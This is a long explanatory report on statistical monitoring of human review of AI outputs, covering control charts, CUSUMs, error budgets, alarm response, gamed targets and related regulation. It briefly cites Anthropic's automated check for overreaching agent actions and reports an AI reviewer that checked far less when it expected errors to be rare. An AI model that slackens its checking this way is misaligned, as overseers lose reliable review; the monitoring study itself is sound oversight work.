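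Whether a human reviewer adds anything after an automated check depends partly on how many false alarms the check raises. Anthropic's earlier post gives results for a quick first stage alone and for a full check, in which a slower second stage reconsiders whatever the first flags. The quick stage missed about 7% of overreaching actions and flagged 8.5% of ordinary ones, while the full check missed 17% and flagged 0.4%. If 10 of 10,000 actions are dangerous, the quick stage would send a reviewer about 860 actions, 9 of them dangerous, and the full check would send about 48, 8 of them dangerous. A reviewer is much more likely to stay attentive when one case in six is a real problem than when one in 90 is, and for many organisations that would be worth missing one more dangerous action.

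A person can also have information the software lacks, such as whether they authorised an action. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as authorised by the user.

Automated checkers need seeded tests too, because they can have the same weakness as people. Lijo's AI reviewer, for example, checked far less when it expected errors to be rare. Instructions to an AI checker should therefore not describe errors as rare unless someone has measured the error rate.

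### Recording a judgement before seeing the AI's

Reviewers can also decide before they see the AI's answer, as Ujué Agudo suggested for VioGén. In Dong and colleagues' study, experts first scored 12 videos on ten aspects without help. They then saw the AI's scores, rated how far they agreed with each, and could revise their own. Their average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points on a five-point scale. When the researchers compared a planted error with a correct score, the experts' agreement ratings favoured the correct score about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

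These results are encouraging but don't prove that the order helped, since no group saw the AI's scores first. The improvement in accuracy may also be smaller than it looks, because the researcher who set the reference scores had read the AI's comments, which could have moved those scores closer to the AI's.

Writing a complete reply before seeing the AI's draft would use up most of the time AI saves, but a reviewer can often record just the main decision much faster. In the refund case from the first section, the reviewer could check the order history and enter the amount owed before seeing the drafted reply. Doing this for a random tenth of cases would take 50 short judgements a week. The log would then show how often reviewers disagreed with the AI and how often they changed their answer to match it, and a second reader could check who had been right.

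## Where should the alarm be set?

An alarm goes off when a review figure passes its control limit. If the limit is close to the figure's normal value, chance alone will often trigger the alarm. If the limit is far from that value, a real decline can continue for weeks without an alarm. Choosing a limit therefore means deciding how many false alarms to accept in exchange for earlier warnings.

Statisticians describe this trade-off with the average run length, the average number of observations before an alarm. It should be long in normal operation, when every alarm is false, and short after performance declines. *Comparison of control charts for monitoring clinical performance using binary data* (Neuburger, Walker and colleagues, 2017) gives run lengths for hospital figures such as the share of patients who die after an operation. In one example, a rate rises from 10% to 15%. On average,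 a chart with one point for every 50 patients gives a false alarm every 5,850 patients and detects the rise after 400. With one point for every 500 patients, false alarms are 16 times rarer, but detection takes 1,000 patients.

An average run length can make early false alarms seem less likely than they are. Some quiet periods are very long and raise the average, so more than half of false alarms come sooner than the average. An alarm that goes off falsely once every 390 weeks on average has a 13% chance of doing so in its first year.

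### Choosing a baseline

The normal value and its usual variation come from a baseline period. Woodall, in a review of control charts in health care, separates monitoring from an earlier analysis of past data, which checks that the process was stable and estimates its normal values. An organisation that skips this analysis may calculate its alarm limits from a period that includes a model update or a change of staff.

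A short baseline gives an imprecise estimate of the normal value. In the running example, reviewers edit 5.9% of 500 outputs a week. With ten weeks of data, the 95% margin of error on that rate would be about 0.65 percentage points either way. If the estimate were that much too low, at 5.25%, the weekly chart described below would take about five weeks to detect a halving of the edit rate, instead of 2.6. Half a year of data would narrow the margin to about 0.4 points.

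A baseline can also be stable because reviewing was consistently poor. Suppose reviewers were already rubber-stamping many drafts when the records began, and caught only 40% of errors while needlessly changing only 1% of sound outputs. The edit rate would have been a steady 2.95%, and a chart based on it would have an upper limit of about 5.2%. If the reviewers then started checking properly and the edit rate rose to 5.9%, the alarm would go off in most weeks.

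The edit rate can't reveal this problem, so the organisation has to measure the catch rate during the baseline period, with seeded errors or blind re-review. If the catch rate is too low, the organisation should repair the review before collecting a new baseline. It can also calculate a target edit rate by putting the required catch rate into the formula from the first section. Neuburger and colleagues point out that an outside target like this changes what an alarm means. The alarm then shows that the process is failing to meet a standard, which may have been true all along.

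Some systems recalculate the baseline continuously. Zamzmi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control*, count it as an advantage that limits can adjust to recent data. For review figures this is risky, because a slow decline becomes part of what counts as normal. If the edit rate fell by 0.1 percentage points a week, it would halve in about 30 weeks without setting off the alarm. It would never be much more than half a point below the average of the previous ten weeks, and the lower limit would be at least two points below that average. It is safer to fix the baseline and change it only after someone has checked that the new level is acceptable.

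### A control chart for the weekly edit rate

The simplest control chart for a share, called a p-chart, plots one point per period between two limits. The usual limits are three standard deviations (three "sigma") from the baseline. The standard deviation measures how far chance typically moves the figure. For a baseline rate *p* and *n* outputs per period, the limits are

*p* ± 3 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

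With *p* = 5.9% and *n* = 500, the standard deviation is 1.05 percentage points, and the limits are about 2.7% and 9.1%. The alarm therefore goes off if reviewers edit 13 or fewer outputs in a week, or 46 or more. In normal operation this happens about once in 390 weeks, usually at the upper limit.

If reviewers checked half as carefully, the catch rate might fall from 80% to 40% and the needless edit rate from 2% to 1%. The overall edit rate would then fall to 2.95%, or 14.75 edits in an average week. That average is just inside the limit, but random variation would trigger the alarm by bringing the count to 13 or below in 38% of weeks. The alarm would therefore take 2.6 weeks on average to go off. Meanwhile, the process would release 15 errors a week instead of 5, or about 39 before the alarm.

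If the AI error rate doubles while reviewers keep checking, as in section four, the upper limit has about a 70% chance of triggering an alarm in the first week. Neither limit helps detect the masked decline from the first section, because the edit rate barely moves.

Managers sometimes wait for several bad weeks in a row before acting, which avoids many false alarms but can make detection much slower. If the chart in the example needed three consecutive weeks below the lower limit, the average delay would rise from 2.6 weeks to about 27, because one lucky week restarts the count. Google's *Alerting on SLOs*, a guide to monitoring software services, advises against such rules for the same reason.

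A better way to use consecutive weeks is to add a second, closer limit. Neuburger and colleagues raise an alarm when two of three consecutive points are beyond two standard deviations, or when eight in a row are on the same side of the baseline. In the example, the two-standard-deviation limit is 3.8%. Adding the two-of-three rule cuts the average delay from 2.6 weeks to 1.8 but causes more false alarms.

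The limits must also change with the number of outputs. In a week with 250 outputs, they would be 1.4% and 10.4%. *The I′-chart* (2026) warns that software often steers people towards one type of chart regardless of their data, and that the wrong chart produces misleading signals.

The formula works badly when few events are expected. Section four's weekly blind re-review of 50 released outputs finds an average of 0.5 errors in an ordinary week. The upper three-sigma limit is 2.6 errors, so three errors raise an alarm, as in that section. If error counts followed the bell-shaped normal distribution, this limit would give a false alarm about once in 740 weeks. The actual rate is once in 72 weeks, because the distribution of small counts is lopsided. Neuburger and colleagues mention a rule of thumb that each period should have at least five expected events, which here would require ten weeks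 of re-review per point. With smaller samples, organisations should calculate the chance of a false alarm directly from the binomial distribution.

### Counting outputs between edits

At a 5.9% edit rate, the lower limit is negative when a period has fewer than about 144 outputs. A team with 100 outputs a week could therefore approve all of them unread, and the weekly chart would never give an alarm for too few edits.

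Such a team can count the outputs between edits. Benneyan (2008), in *Design use and performance of control charts for improvement*, recommends counting cases between events when event rates are low. If each output has a 5.9% chance of an edit, the chance of 114 in a row without one is 0.941¹¹⁴, or about one in a thousand.

An alarm set at 114 unedited outputs in a row would go off by chance about once in 17,000 outputs, or roughly every three years for this team. If reviewers stopped editing, it would go off in just over a week. If they edited half as often as before, it would take about 1,000 outputs on average, or ten weeks.

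The standard version of this method, the g-chart, plots a point each time an event occurs. If reviewers stop editing, no new points appear, and the chart stays as it was at the last edit. The software therefore has to compare the running count with the limit after every output.

### Adding up the evidence

A weekly chart mostly judges each week on its own, so two slightly low weeks may not set off the alarm even if they are suspicious together. A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up the evidence from one output to the next. It compares two possible edit rates, such as the normal 5.9% and a worrying 3%. After each output *i*, software updates a running total *S*:

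*Sᵢ* = max(0, *Sᵢ*₋₁ + *wᵢ*)

The weight *w* is the logarithm of how much more likely the result is at 3% than at 5.9%.

- For an unedited output, *w* = ln(0.97/0.941) ≈ +0.030.
- For an edited output, *w* = ln(0.03/0.059) ≈ −0.676.

Each unedited output raises the total a little, because it is slightly more likely when the edit rate is 3%. Each edit lowers the total a lot, because an edit is about half as likely at that rate. For example, 50 unedited outputs in a row take the total from zero to about 1.5, and one edit then brings it down to about 0.8. The total can't go below zero, so a long period of good reviewing doesn't delay the detection of a later decline.

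In normal operation, reviewers edit about one output in 17, often enough to keep the total near zero. If the edit rate halves to 2.95%, they edit about one in 34, and the total tends to rise between edits by more than each edit lowers it. The alarm goes off when the total reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 7, false alarms occur about once in 250 weeks, and the CUSUM detects the halved edit rate after about 660 outputs, or 1.3 weeks. Raising the threshold to 9.3 makes false alarms as rare as those on the lower side of the weekly chart, and the CUSUM still detects the drop sooner than the chart does.

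| Alarm for too few edits, 500 outputs a week | Average time between false alarms | Average delay if the edit rate halves | Delay if edits stop completely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly chart, 13 edits or fewer | 2,500 weeks | 2.6 weeks | 1 week |
| CUSUM, threshold 9.3 | 2,500 weeks | 1.8 weeks | 0.6 weeks |
| CUSUM, threshold 7 | 250 weeks | 1.3 weeks | 0.5 weeks |
| 114 unedited outputs in a row | 35 weeks | 2.0 weeks | 0.2 weeks |

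These figures assume that the baseline is exactly right, that the decline is sudden, and that an output's chance of being edited doesn't depend on whether others are edited. If similar drafts arrive in batches, edits will cluster, and false alarms will be more common than the table shows.

The CUSUM also suits the smaller team. With 100 outputs a week, a threshold of 5 would give false alarms about as often as the count of 114 unedited outputs, but it would detect a halved edit rate in 4.5 weeks instead of ten.

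A CUSUM is best at detecting the change it was designed for. *Statistical Process Control*, a set of lecture slides (Bourazas, 2026), states that a correctly tuned CUSUM has the shortest delay of any chart with the same false-alarm rate. But if the edit rate in the example fell only to 4.5%, the total would still tend to fall back towards zero, and the alarm could take a very long time to sound. The alternative rate should therefore be set at the smallest decline that the organisation would want to act on.

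### Averages that favour recent weeks

An exponentially weighted moving average, or EWMA, is easier to read than a CUSUM because it is still a percentage. Each week, the new average combines the latest edit rate with the previous average. If the latest week has a weight of 20%, the three-sigma limits in the running example are about 4.8% and 7.0%. These limits are closer together than the weekly chart's because averaging removes some of the chance variation. If the edit rate fell to 2.95%, the average would drop from 5.9% to about 5.3% after one week and 4.8% after two, so the alarm would usually come in the second or third week.

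Studies differ on whether the CUSUM or the EWMA detects a change faster. Neuburger and colleagues calculate that detecting a fall in a rate from 10% to 5% takes 270 patients with a CUSUM, 500 with a p-chart and 520 with an EWMA. When they plotted real data on deaths after bowel-cancer surgery at one hospital, the CUSUM gave an alarm in month 9, the EWMA in month 12 and the p-chart in month 13. The p-chart gave its alarm only because of the eight-in-a-row rule.

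Inadomi, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Prospective monitoring of imaging guideline adherence by physicians in a surgical collaborative*, found that the EWMA gave the earliest alarm. They simulated a urology practice with only 26 relevant patients per quarter, where the share of patients given an unnecessary bone scan rose from 5.9% to 11.4%. (The 5.9% matches the edit rate in the running example by coincidence.) On average, the EWMA took 5.5 quarters to give an alarm, the CUSUM for individual patients took 6.7 and the p-chart took 23, or nearly six years.

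The order probably depends on the settings. When Neuburger and colleagues gave recent patients less weight in the bowel-cancer example, the EWMA alarmed in month 10 instead of month 12. A team with several hundred outputs a week can reasonably start with a weekly chart and the two-of-three rule, which are easy to set up in a spreadsheet. A team with a few dozen outputs a week gains much more from a CUSUM or an EWMA.

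People also have to understand the chart they use. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* (Cordier, Prieur and colleagues, 2024) describes a compromise designed for surgeons. The chart plots complications so far minus the number expected, and a CUSUM running in the background marks stretches that are unlikely to be chance. In a review process, the equivalent line would plot edits so far minus the number expected. If the edit rate halved, the line would fall by about 15 a week, which is easier to explain at a meeting than a CUSUM of 7.

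### Control charts on medical AI

Hospitals have used control charts for decades, but there is little published experience of using them on AI systems. At Mayo Clinic, the charts helped staff notice algorithms that had stopped running (see section four). Two other studies tested more sensitive charts on stored or simulated data.

Zamzmi and colleagues monitored the images going into an AI system. In one simulation, a hospital received 100 CT images a day. At most 1% had the wrong orientation in the first month, and 3% to 5% did in the second. A CUSUM gave an alarm two days after the change. A three-sigma chart of the daily average gave its first alarm on day 34, and most later days were within its limits even though the problem continued. This was partly because 95 or more normal images a day diluted the few wrong ones in the average.

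The researchers also applied three-sigma limits to individual images. Their best method flagged 98.5% of the CT images with the wrong orientation, but it also flagged about 12% of the correctly oriented ones. Three-sigma limits should flag only about 0.3% of normally distributed values. At 100 correctly oriented images a day, staff would get about 12 false alarms. An organisation should therefore run a new alarm silently on data known to be fault-free and count the false alarms before asking anyone to respond.

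*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a feasibility study published in September 2026, monitored two commercial AI systems for chest X-rays at two British hospital trusts. The researchers used two CUSUMs for each finding the AI could report, one to detect a doubling of the odds that the AI would report it ("over-finding") and one to detect a halving ("under-finding"). No standard table of thresholds applied because the expected rate varied with the patient's age and sex, so the researchers simulated 5,000 sequences of normal operation for each finding and chose thresholds at which about 5% of the sequences would give a false alarm.

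Most findings at the site with usable data were stable. Four gave alarms, including over-finding of mediastinal mass (a growth in the middle of the chest) by one system and under-finding of aortic arch calcification by the other. The researchers did not adjust for the number of charts. With a 5% chance of a false alarm on each, 80 independent charts would give four false alarms on average, so some of these alarms may be due to chance. Nobody checked the AI's findings against the right answers, so it is unclear whether any of the four changes made the AI less accurate.

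FAMOS also charted how often each of eight readers accepted the AI's output, which is close to charting the edit rate of individual reviewers. Each read 180 X-rays over three months. No reader crossed the control limits, but a separate statistical model showed that agreement at one site rose from roughly 71% in the first session to 83% in the tenth. One reader there was approaching the upper limit, while another was agreeing less and less. The rise could reflect growing automation bias, or the readers could have learned when the AI was right. The study can't distinguish these explanations. Also, 180 decisions per reader is not many for a control chart.

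### Too many alarms and misleading averages

A three-sigma chart gives a false alarm about once in 370 observations, according to *Average Run Length (ARL)*, a guide from the software company SigmaXL. Ten independent charts, each read once a day, would therefore give a false alarm about every 37 days, or ten a year. If the process also has two real declines a year and the charts detect both, only two of about twelve alarms a year would be real.

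Staff who get this many false alarms may start to dismiss the real ones. This alarm fatigue is the same problem as the alert fatigue among doctors discussed in section three.

Widening the limits makes false alarms rarer but can make real changes take much longer to detect. To have one false alarm in 370 days across all ten charts, each chart would need limits about 3.6 standard deviations from its baseline. On the weekly edit chart, limits that wide would increase the average time to detect a halved edit rate from 2.6 weeks to about eight. Keeping to the few alarms recommended in section four is usually better than widening the limits.

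Charts still need limits, because people react to chance movements even without them. Neuburger and colleagues cite a review of 1,488 charts used by English hospital boards, of which only 6% had limits showing the role of chance. According to *Retrospective evaluation of an intervention based on training sessions*, people tend to fix on a chart's latest and most extreme points, and limits help them avoid overreacting. It also cites a randomised trial in which the use of control charts was associated with fewer adverse outcomes of surgery. This suggests that the charts can improve a process as well as describe it, though the trial did not involve AI.

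A change in the mix of cases can trigger an alarm even if the reviewers and the AI haven't changed. Suppose reviewers edit 2% of replies about accounts and 15% of replies about refunds, and 30% of cases are refunds. The overall edit rate is 5.9%. If refunds fall to 10% of cases, the edit rate drops to 3.3%, and the weekly chart will trigger an alarm after about a month on average. A change in the mix can also hide a drop in editing. If refunds rise to 60% of cases while reviewers start editing both kinds half as often, the edit rate is 4.9%, and the chart probably won't trigger an alarm.

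Hospitals handle this by comparing each result with the expected result for that patient. *Risk adjusted EWMA control chart based on support vector machine* notes that an ordinary CUSUM may signal a change in the patients rather than in the surgery. Cordier and colleagues estimated the risk of each operation from the patient's age, illnesses and other details. A support team could more simply calculate the expected number of edits from each week's mix of replies. With 450 account replies and 50 refund replies, it would expect 9 + 7.5 = 16.5 edits, so a week with 16 edits would be normal.

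Averages can also hide a change in one reviewer's behavior. Suppose five people review 100 outputs each and one of them stops editing. The team's edit rate falls from 5.9% to 4.7%, and the weekly chart takes about 90 weeks on average to give an alarm. A count of that reviewer's unedited outputs would reach 114 in just over a week. Similarly, if an AI system starts giving bad answers in one language, the overall figure may barely move when few customers use that language.

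Giving each reviewer a separate chart brings back the problem of false alarms. Five charts would together give a false alarm about every 35 weeks, which is manageable, but 50 would give one about every three and a half weeks, so large teams would need a higher limit for each person. Individual alarms also have serious consequences if managers treat them as proof of carelessness. Benneyan's advice to use the data for improvement rather than blame is sensible here, because the reviewer may have been given easier cases.

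### Limits based on harm

Control limits show when a process has changed, but they don't show whether it is good enough. A process that steadily releases errors in 6% of its outputs will stay within limits calculated from its own past data. An organisation therefore also needs a fixed limit based on how much harm it is willing to accept.

Suppose an AI draft, including its review, saves 15 minutes compared with writing the reply by hand, and an escaped error takes ten hours to fix, as in section five. At 500 drafts a week, the AI saves 125 hours. If handwritten replies contained no errors, 12.5 escaped errors a week would cancel that saving, so the break-even escape rate would be 2.5%. Errors in handwritten replies would raise this rate, and harm to customers that doesn't show up as staff time would lower it.

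Software companies set limits like this with error budgets. A company first chooses a service level objective, or SLO, such as 99.9% of requests succeeding over 30 days. The remaining 0.1% is the budget for failures. The burn rate is how fast failures use up the budget. At a burn rate of 1, the budget lasts exactly 30 days, and at a burn rate of 10, it lasts three. Google recommends these alerts as a starting point:

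| Share of the 30-day budget used | Time taken | Burn rate | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 hour | 14.4 | Call an engineer immediately |
| 5% | 6 hours | 6 | Call an engineer immediately |
| 10% | 3 days | 1 | Open a ticket for the next working day |

Severe failures therefore reach someone quickly, and mild but persistent ones still get attention. Google adds a second, shorter window to each alert to check whether the failures are still happening, so the alert stops soon after someone fixes the problem. SoundCloud's *Alerting on SLOs like Pros* reports that the music service adopted this approach to protect users without flooding its engineers with alerts.

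In the running example, an organisation might allow escaped errors in 2% of outputs, or 40 every four weeks. Normal operation would use half that budget. After the masked decline from the first section, the process would release 30 errors a week and use up the budget in about nine days.

But a web server usually detects a failed request at once, whereas most errors that escape review go unnoticed. If the organisation re-reviews 50 of 500 outputs, each error it finds represents about ten errors across the full set, or a quarter of the error budget. Google describes the same difficulty with small services. At ten requests an hour, a single failure uses 13.9% of the monthly error budget for a service with a 99.9% target and triggers an urgent alert. Google's suggestions include combining related services, using a longer window and generating artificial requests.

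Combining similar queues and extending the window should also work for AI review. Artificial cases are less helpful because they measure the share of seeded errors that reviewers catch, not the number of real errors that reach customers. Error budgets therefore suit failures that are visible immediately, such as missing outputs or replies sent to the wrong customer. For errors that only a second reader can find, the organisation needs statistics from re-review, which take longer to collect.

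Fixed limits can also be impossible to reach. Google gives the example of a service that only has to succeed 90% of the time. A total outage uses 1.4% of its monthly error budget in an hour, so an alert set at 2% an hour could never go off. The negative lower limit on a small team's edit chart has the same problem. Before relying on an alarm, someone should work out which results would trigger it and test it with a simulated failure.

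### What an alarm should trigger

Most of the research covers how to detect a change but not how to respond to it. FAMOS did not evaluate corrective actions, and it lists thresholds for escalating a problem as future work. The following procedure is therefore a reasonable design, but it has not been tested.

Whoever responds to an alarm should first check the data. Within an hour, they can trace many alarms to a broken log, a missing batch of cases or a change in the case mix. They should then break the figure down by reviewer and type of case, and compare it with the dates of changes to the model, its instructions and the review form. Zamzmi and colleagues stress that an alarm shows that something has changed but doesn't identify the cause. In one of their tests, the alarm followed the arrival of children's X-rays, but a difference in hospital, equipment or imaging technique could also have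 caused it.

A CUSUM helps date the start of a decline. Cordier and colleagues start the suspicious period when the CUSUM total was last at zero. This date is only an estimate, but the organisation can use it to decide which released outputs to examine first.

If the data are sound, someone should re-review a larger sample of the outputs released since that date. Three errors in a sample of 50 are enough for an alarm but not for a firm conclusion, because they are consistent with escape rates from about 1% to 17%. If a sample of 200 contains 12 errors, the range narrows to about 3% to 10%, entirely above the 2.5% break-even point. At three minutes each, the 200 checks take ten hours, so two people could finish them in a day.

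Release doesn't have to stop while this happens. The organisation can send the outputs that could do the most harm to a second reviewer and let the rest continue. It should stop releasing AI outputs in three situations:

- The larger sample shows that the escape rate is above the limit based on harm.
- Someone finds an error that did or could have done serious harm, and the same cause could produce another.
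- The logs are so incomplete that nobody can establish what went out.

Stopping is realistic only if the organisation has a fallback. In the running example, writing every reply by hand would take an extra 125 hours a week, which is the work of about three full-time staff. An organisation without those people could return to an earlier version of the AI system, if that version was sound, or handle only urgent cases for a few days. If it arranges this in advance, the person responding to the alarm won't have to choose between releasing bad replies and sending none.

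One named person should own the alarm, with a deputy for absences. The owner needs the authority to stop release without asking the manager whose team would fall behind. A three-day wait for permission would cancel most of the CUSUM's advantage over the weekly chart.

The owner should also record the cause of each alarm, including false ones. If nearly all of them are false, the limits are too close. If complaints repeatedly reveal declines before the alarm does, the limits are too far away or the organisation is monitoring the wrong figure. Keeping these records depends on having the underlying data, which can be deleted. The FAMOS platform kept its raw monitoring data for only 30 days, and the researchers lost two of their three analyses at one site because they extracted the data too late.

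After an alarm, the CUSUM restarts from zero. In the running example, if the owner resets it without finding the cause and the decline continues, the next alarm will come 1.3 weeks later on average. Restarting a stopped process should require a fresh re-review sample with an acceptable escape rate. If the fix has changed the model, the instructions or the way people review, the old limits no longer apply and the organisation needs a new baseline.

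## What changes when a review figure becomes a target or a legal duty?

The alarms in the previous section are designed for a figure that nobody is trying to move. Once a reviewer's pay, a manager's bonus or an organisation's legal position depends on the figure, people do try to move it, and there is usually an easier way than improving the review. Economists call this Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who observed in the 1970s that statistical patterns tend to break down when officials start using them for control.

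### How targets distort the common figures

Reviewers in the running example edit about 30 of 500 outputs a week and catch 20 of the 25 errors. Suppose a manager worried about rubber-stamping requires them to edit at least 10% of outputs, or 50 a week. They can meet the target by changing a word in another 20 or so error-free drafts, which takes a few minutes and catches no more errors. A reviewer who reads nothing can also meet it by altering the greeting in every tenth draft, while all 25 errors go out.

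The target also makes the alarm for too few edits useless, because reviewers who add edits to meet it will report about 50 a week whether or not they are catching errors. At a real edit rate of 10%, chance would move the weekly count by about 7 in either direction, so a long run of weeks at 50 or 51 suggests that reviewers are editing to meet the target.

A maximum override rate can do more damage. If the limit is 3%, reviewers may change only 15 outputs a week. Even if they cut all needless edits first, they would have to release 5 errors they had noticed, doubling escaped errors from 5 to 10. If they cut needed and needless edits in proportion, about 15 errors would go out. The limit does the most harm when the AI gets worse. If the AI error rate doubles to 10%, the override rate stays at 3%, but at least 35 of the 50 faulty outputs would go out, compared with 10 if reviewers were free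 to correct what they found.

Reviewers can meet a minimum review time by leaving a draft open while they do something else. Even honest reviewers may do worse under such a rule if their hours are fixed. Suppose 400 of 500 outputs are easy and need a minute and a half each, and the other 100 need nine minutes each, for a total of 25 hours. With a three-minute minimum, the easy outputs take 20 hours, which leaves five hours for the hard ones, or three minutes each instead of nine. The average review time is three minutes in both cases.

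Signals that arrive after the review, such as complaints, can also be gamed. A team that has to reduce complaints can make fewer errors or make the complaint form harder to find, and hiding the form is easier. Similarly, if every approval needs a written reason, reviewers can paste the same sentence each time.

### The 1% target at naviHealth

The best-known report of a target for agreeing with an algorithm is *UnitedHealth pushed employees to follow an algorithm to cut off Medicare patients' rehab care* (Ross and Herman, STAT, 2023), an investigation of naviHealth, a subsidiary of the American health insurer UnitedHealth. naviHealth's software predicted how many days an older patient would need in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. Ross and Herman report that the company set its case managers a goal for 2023 of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted days, and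 that former employees said they could lose their jobs if they missed it.

UnitedHealth replied that the tool did not make coverage decisions. It described the prediction as a guide for telling families and care providers what help a patient might need, and said coverage depended on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan. Patients' families sued in November 2023. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed some of their claims and let others continue, without deciding whether the denials were wrong.

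For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to a case manager's average instead, shorter stays for other patients would have to offset one patient's extra week. Even with unbiased predictions, the average would often miss the target by chance. If individual stays typically differ from the prediction by eight days, the average over 100 patients will be off by about 0.8 days, or 4%. Staff who regularly hit 1% would therefore probably be adjusting stays to match the predictions.

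Even if UnitedHealth's reply accurately describes its formal rules, this problem could remain, because a case manager may have full authority to recommend a longer stay but still have good reason to fear doing so.

A target like this also makes comparing predicted stays with actual ones an unreliable test of the algorithm. If staff end stays near the predicted date, the two will match whatever the algorithm predicts, so a prediction that is a week too short will look accurate.

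### Figures that are harder to game

Reviewers directly control how many drafts they edit and how long they keep each one open, so those figures are easy to game. They have much less control over a catch rate measured with seeded errors, because they don't know which drafts contain the errors. They can still raise it by rejecting anything doubtful, but this also raises the needless edit rate. An organisation that judges reviewers on both figures removes most of the benefit of doing so. It also needs enough seeded errors to judge each reviewer (see section six).

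The people who run the test can still game it. In the clinic notes example in section six, a test with equal numbers of wrong dates and missing allergy warnings gave a catch rate of about 63%. A manager who needs to report a better result can raise the share of wrong dates, which are easier to spot, to nine in ten of the seeded errors. The catch rate then rises to about 89%, though reviewers are no better at catching either kind of error. Someone outside the team should therefore choose the seeded errors and keep the mix the same from one period to the next. Blind re-review needs the same independence, because a second reader who reports to the same manager has a reason to find few errors.

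An organisation should not use the same figure as both a target and an alarm. The edit rate and review time are early signals that are easy to collect, but they stay useful only while reviewers have nothing to gain by changing them.

### The same override rate, read in two ways

Regulators have mostly avoided numerical targets. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, published in May 2026, is a self-assessment tool for EU institutions. One of its questions is whether the institution has defined indicators for its oversight. It gives error detection rate and override frequency as examples but sets no value for either.

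The checklist's only percentage, a 10% sample of decision logs for auditing, is also an example. In the running example that is 50 outputs a week, the same size as the re-review sample in section four. A fixed percentage suits other volumes less well, because an audit's precision depends mainly on how many logs the auditor reads. With 40 decisions, a 10% sample is four logs, from which the auditor can learn almost nothing about the other 36.

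The checklist also suggests other steps that would help an institution measure review properly: injecting simulated anomalies and recording how accurately operators respond, testing operators' decisions without the system's help, and limiting each operator's workload per shift. But the EDPS states that the checklist is not a formal compliance tool, so completing it does not show that an institution has complied with the law.

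The checklist also treats frequent intervention as a sign that a system is badly designed and should not be in use. Override frequency is therefore an indicator of working oversight and, when high, evidence against the system. For 15 years, American bank supervisors emphasised the second interpretation. In their 2011 guidance on model risk, SR 11-7, they described overrides as a sign that a model was not performing as intended or had limitations. They told banks to examine the reasons for overrides and track the results, and said that a high override rate was often a sign that the model needed revision.

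Both readings are possible because the override rate, as given in the first section, is *e·s* + (1 − *e*)·*f*. A bank supervisor who sees a high rate suspects a high AI error rate, *e*, while a data protection regulator who sees a low rate suspects a low catch rate, *s*. Neither can be sure without knowing the other quantity. The 2011 guidance partly addressed this with its advice to track how overrides turned out. If loan officers approve 100 applicants whom the model would have refused, the bank can later see how many repaid.

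That advice is no longer in force. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced SR 11-7. The monitoring section of the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) does not mention overrides. It refers to performance thresholds, but each bank sets its own. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance. The agencies also withdrew a 1997 bulletin on examining credit-scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

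The new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, and therefore most of the drafting systems discussed here. It leaves the choice of controls for these kinds of AI to each bank's risk management. KPMG reports that the agencies plan to request information on AI models, including generative and agentic ones. A bank could reasonably keep analysing its overrides in the meantime, since the reasons for doing so have not changed.

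### Rules about what the reviewer does

Under Article 22A of the UK GDPR, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The rules on automated decisions apply only to significant decisions, meaning those with legal or similarly serious effects on someone, such as refusing a benefit or freezing a bank account. Most of the customer replies in the running example would not count as significant decisions.

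The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, has drafted an explanation of the test. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) gives five criteria. The reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence that outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks;
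- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

These criteria apply to every decision about a person, and the organisation should keep a record of how the reviewer was involved. An override rate alone cannot show whether the criteria were met. A reviewer who properly examines 500 sound decisions has been meaningfully involved even if they change none, and reversing every tenth decision at random would not count as meaningful involvement.

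The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, part of a March 2026 report on recruitment, covers employers' use of tools that score job applicants. Most employers the ICO asked thought the tools only supported decisions, because a manager looked at the scores and chose who went forward. But the ICO often saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at low-scoring candidates' results. In its case study, a manager reads the applications marked green, but glances at those marked red and clicks a button to reject them. The ICO counts the red rejections as solely automated.

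An average review time can hide how little attention most candidates get. Suppose a manager spends ten minutes on each of 50 candidates scored green and five seconds on each of 450 scored red. The average is just over a minute per candidate, which looks like a quick but real review, although nine in ten candidates got almost none. An employer should break down review times by score.

Employers can respond by making sure a person is meaningfully involved in every decision, or by accepting that some decisions are automated and applying the law's safeguards. These include telling people about the decision, letting them contest it, and letting them ask for a person to intervene. Section six suggests that reviewers spend their time on the 150 riskiest of 500 outputs. If those outputs were significant decisions about people in the UK, the other 350 would be solely automated, because the ICO does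 not accept ad hoc spot checks as meaningful involvement in the unchecked decisions. The arrangement could still be lawful with the safeguards, though the law restricts it further for health data and other sensitive information.

The ICO's guidance on automated decisions appears to be still in draft. Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reports that the consultation closed on 29 May 2026 and that the ICO expected to publish a final version that summer. But the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (13 November 2026) still refers to it as forthcoming. Article 22A is already law, but a separate statutory code, which courts will have to take into account, is not expected to take effect until 2027.

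The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 under the EU's version of these rules after finding that the company had automatically deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings between 2018 and 2022 (EDPB, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*). Uber has appealed. It says the fine is disproportionate and that people are now involved in such decisions (Biçer, 2026, *Dutch data regulator fines Uber nearly $1B over driver treatment, account suspensions*). A fine like that gives companies a strong reason to put a person in the process, and regulators will have good reason to ask what that person does.

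Arizona's House Bill 2175, passed in 2025, applies a similar idea to health insurance. Before an insurer denies a claim as medically unnecessary, its medical director must review the denial individually and exercise independent medical judgement, and may not rely solely on a recommendation from another source. The law sets no minimum review time, but the average of 1.2 seconds per denial reported at Cigna would be very hard to reconcile with it.

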